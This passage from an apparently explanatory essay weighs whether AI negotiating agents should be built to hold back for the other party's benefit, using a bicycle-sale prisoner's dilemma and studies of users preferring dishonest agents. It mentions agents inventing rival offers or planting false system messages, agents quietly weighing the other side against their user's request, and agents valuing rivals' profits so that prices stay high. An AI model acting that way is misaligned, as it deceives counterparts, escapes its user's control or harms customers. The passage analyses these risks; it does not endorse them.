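| **Your agent asks for $65** | $16.25 | $10.50 |

The best argument for the proposal is that it serves users' own interests. If every agent holds back, everybody gets $15 instead of $10.50, because each user loses a little when selling but gains more when buying.

But the table also shows a prisoner's dilemma. You gain another $1.25 per bargain by using an agent that asks for $65, whatever other people's agents do. A developer that built restraint into its agents would give its users a reason to switch to a competitor.

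Some evidence suggests that users would leave an honest agent for a dishonest one. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed people records of how agents had reported past die rolls, then let them choose an agent. People preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine than if it was a human.

People may be less tempted to use a ruthless agent when the benefit is small or hard to see. Realtid reports that in Anthropic's book market, a ruthless agent gained only 0.02 more than a considerate one on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who sells one bicycle a year would hardly notice losing $2.50, but a dealer who sells 10,000 would lose $25,000, so businesses are more likely to switch to a ruthless agent.

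A dealer also has little to gain from a general norm. Someone who always sells gives up $2.50 on each sale and never receives the buyer's $11.50. The buyers could compensate the dealer, but a weight inside the agent would not cause them to do so. The claim that everyone gains therefore holds only for people who are regularly on both sides.

Even if the norm would benefit users, they also have reason to object that an agent that quietly gives weight to the other side is not acting solely for them. If a user asked for the best price and the agent accepted a worse one out of consideration for the other side, the user would have a control problem that the developer had created on purpose. Disclosure would help, because users could then consent to the restraint, but those who did not consent could switch to another provider.

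An agent that cares about the other side is also easier to manipulate. The other side can exaggerate its need, as the stranger did with the urgent request for the emails. The agent would have to judge which claims to believe, and an honest counterpart with a modest need might get less than one that made its need up.

The same norm could do real harm between firms that set prices, because agents that value a rival's profit can keep prices high at customers' expense. The norm would have to cover the interests of everyone the deal affects, or apply only to bargains like the bicycle sale, where nobody outside the deal loses.

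### What would keep agents from defecting

Restraint can survive if agents hold back only with others that do the same. Suppose your agent asks for $65 when it sells, and with probability p other agents recognise this and ask you for $65 when you buy. Your average gain per bargain is then 16.25 − 5.75p dollars, which is less than the $15 from holding back once p exceeds about 0.22. As with the visible weights in the price game, the agents need some way to observe one another, but here it only has to work about one time in four.

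A reputation for restraint may be hard to establish. In the climate game's mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the agents, when the agents had actually contributed slightly more. Users who expect other people's agents to be selfish have less reason to restrain their own, even if they are wrong.

A single rule for all developers would remove the need for users to trust each other. If every certified agent were equally restrained, nobody could gain by switching between them. Businesses could still build their own agents on openly available models, so the rule would also need to penalize the use of uncertified agents or require other agents to refuse to deal with them.

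Any such rule would be easier to enforce against dishonesty than against greed. If an agent invents a rival offer or plants a false system message, the transcript contains the evidence. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. But when a seller's agent refuses to go below $65, an auditor can't tell from the transcript whether the agent gave too little weight to the buyer or the seller really would not accept less. The auditor would need to know the seller's true limit, which the seller has good reason to keep private.
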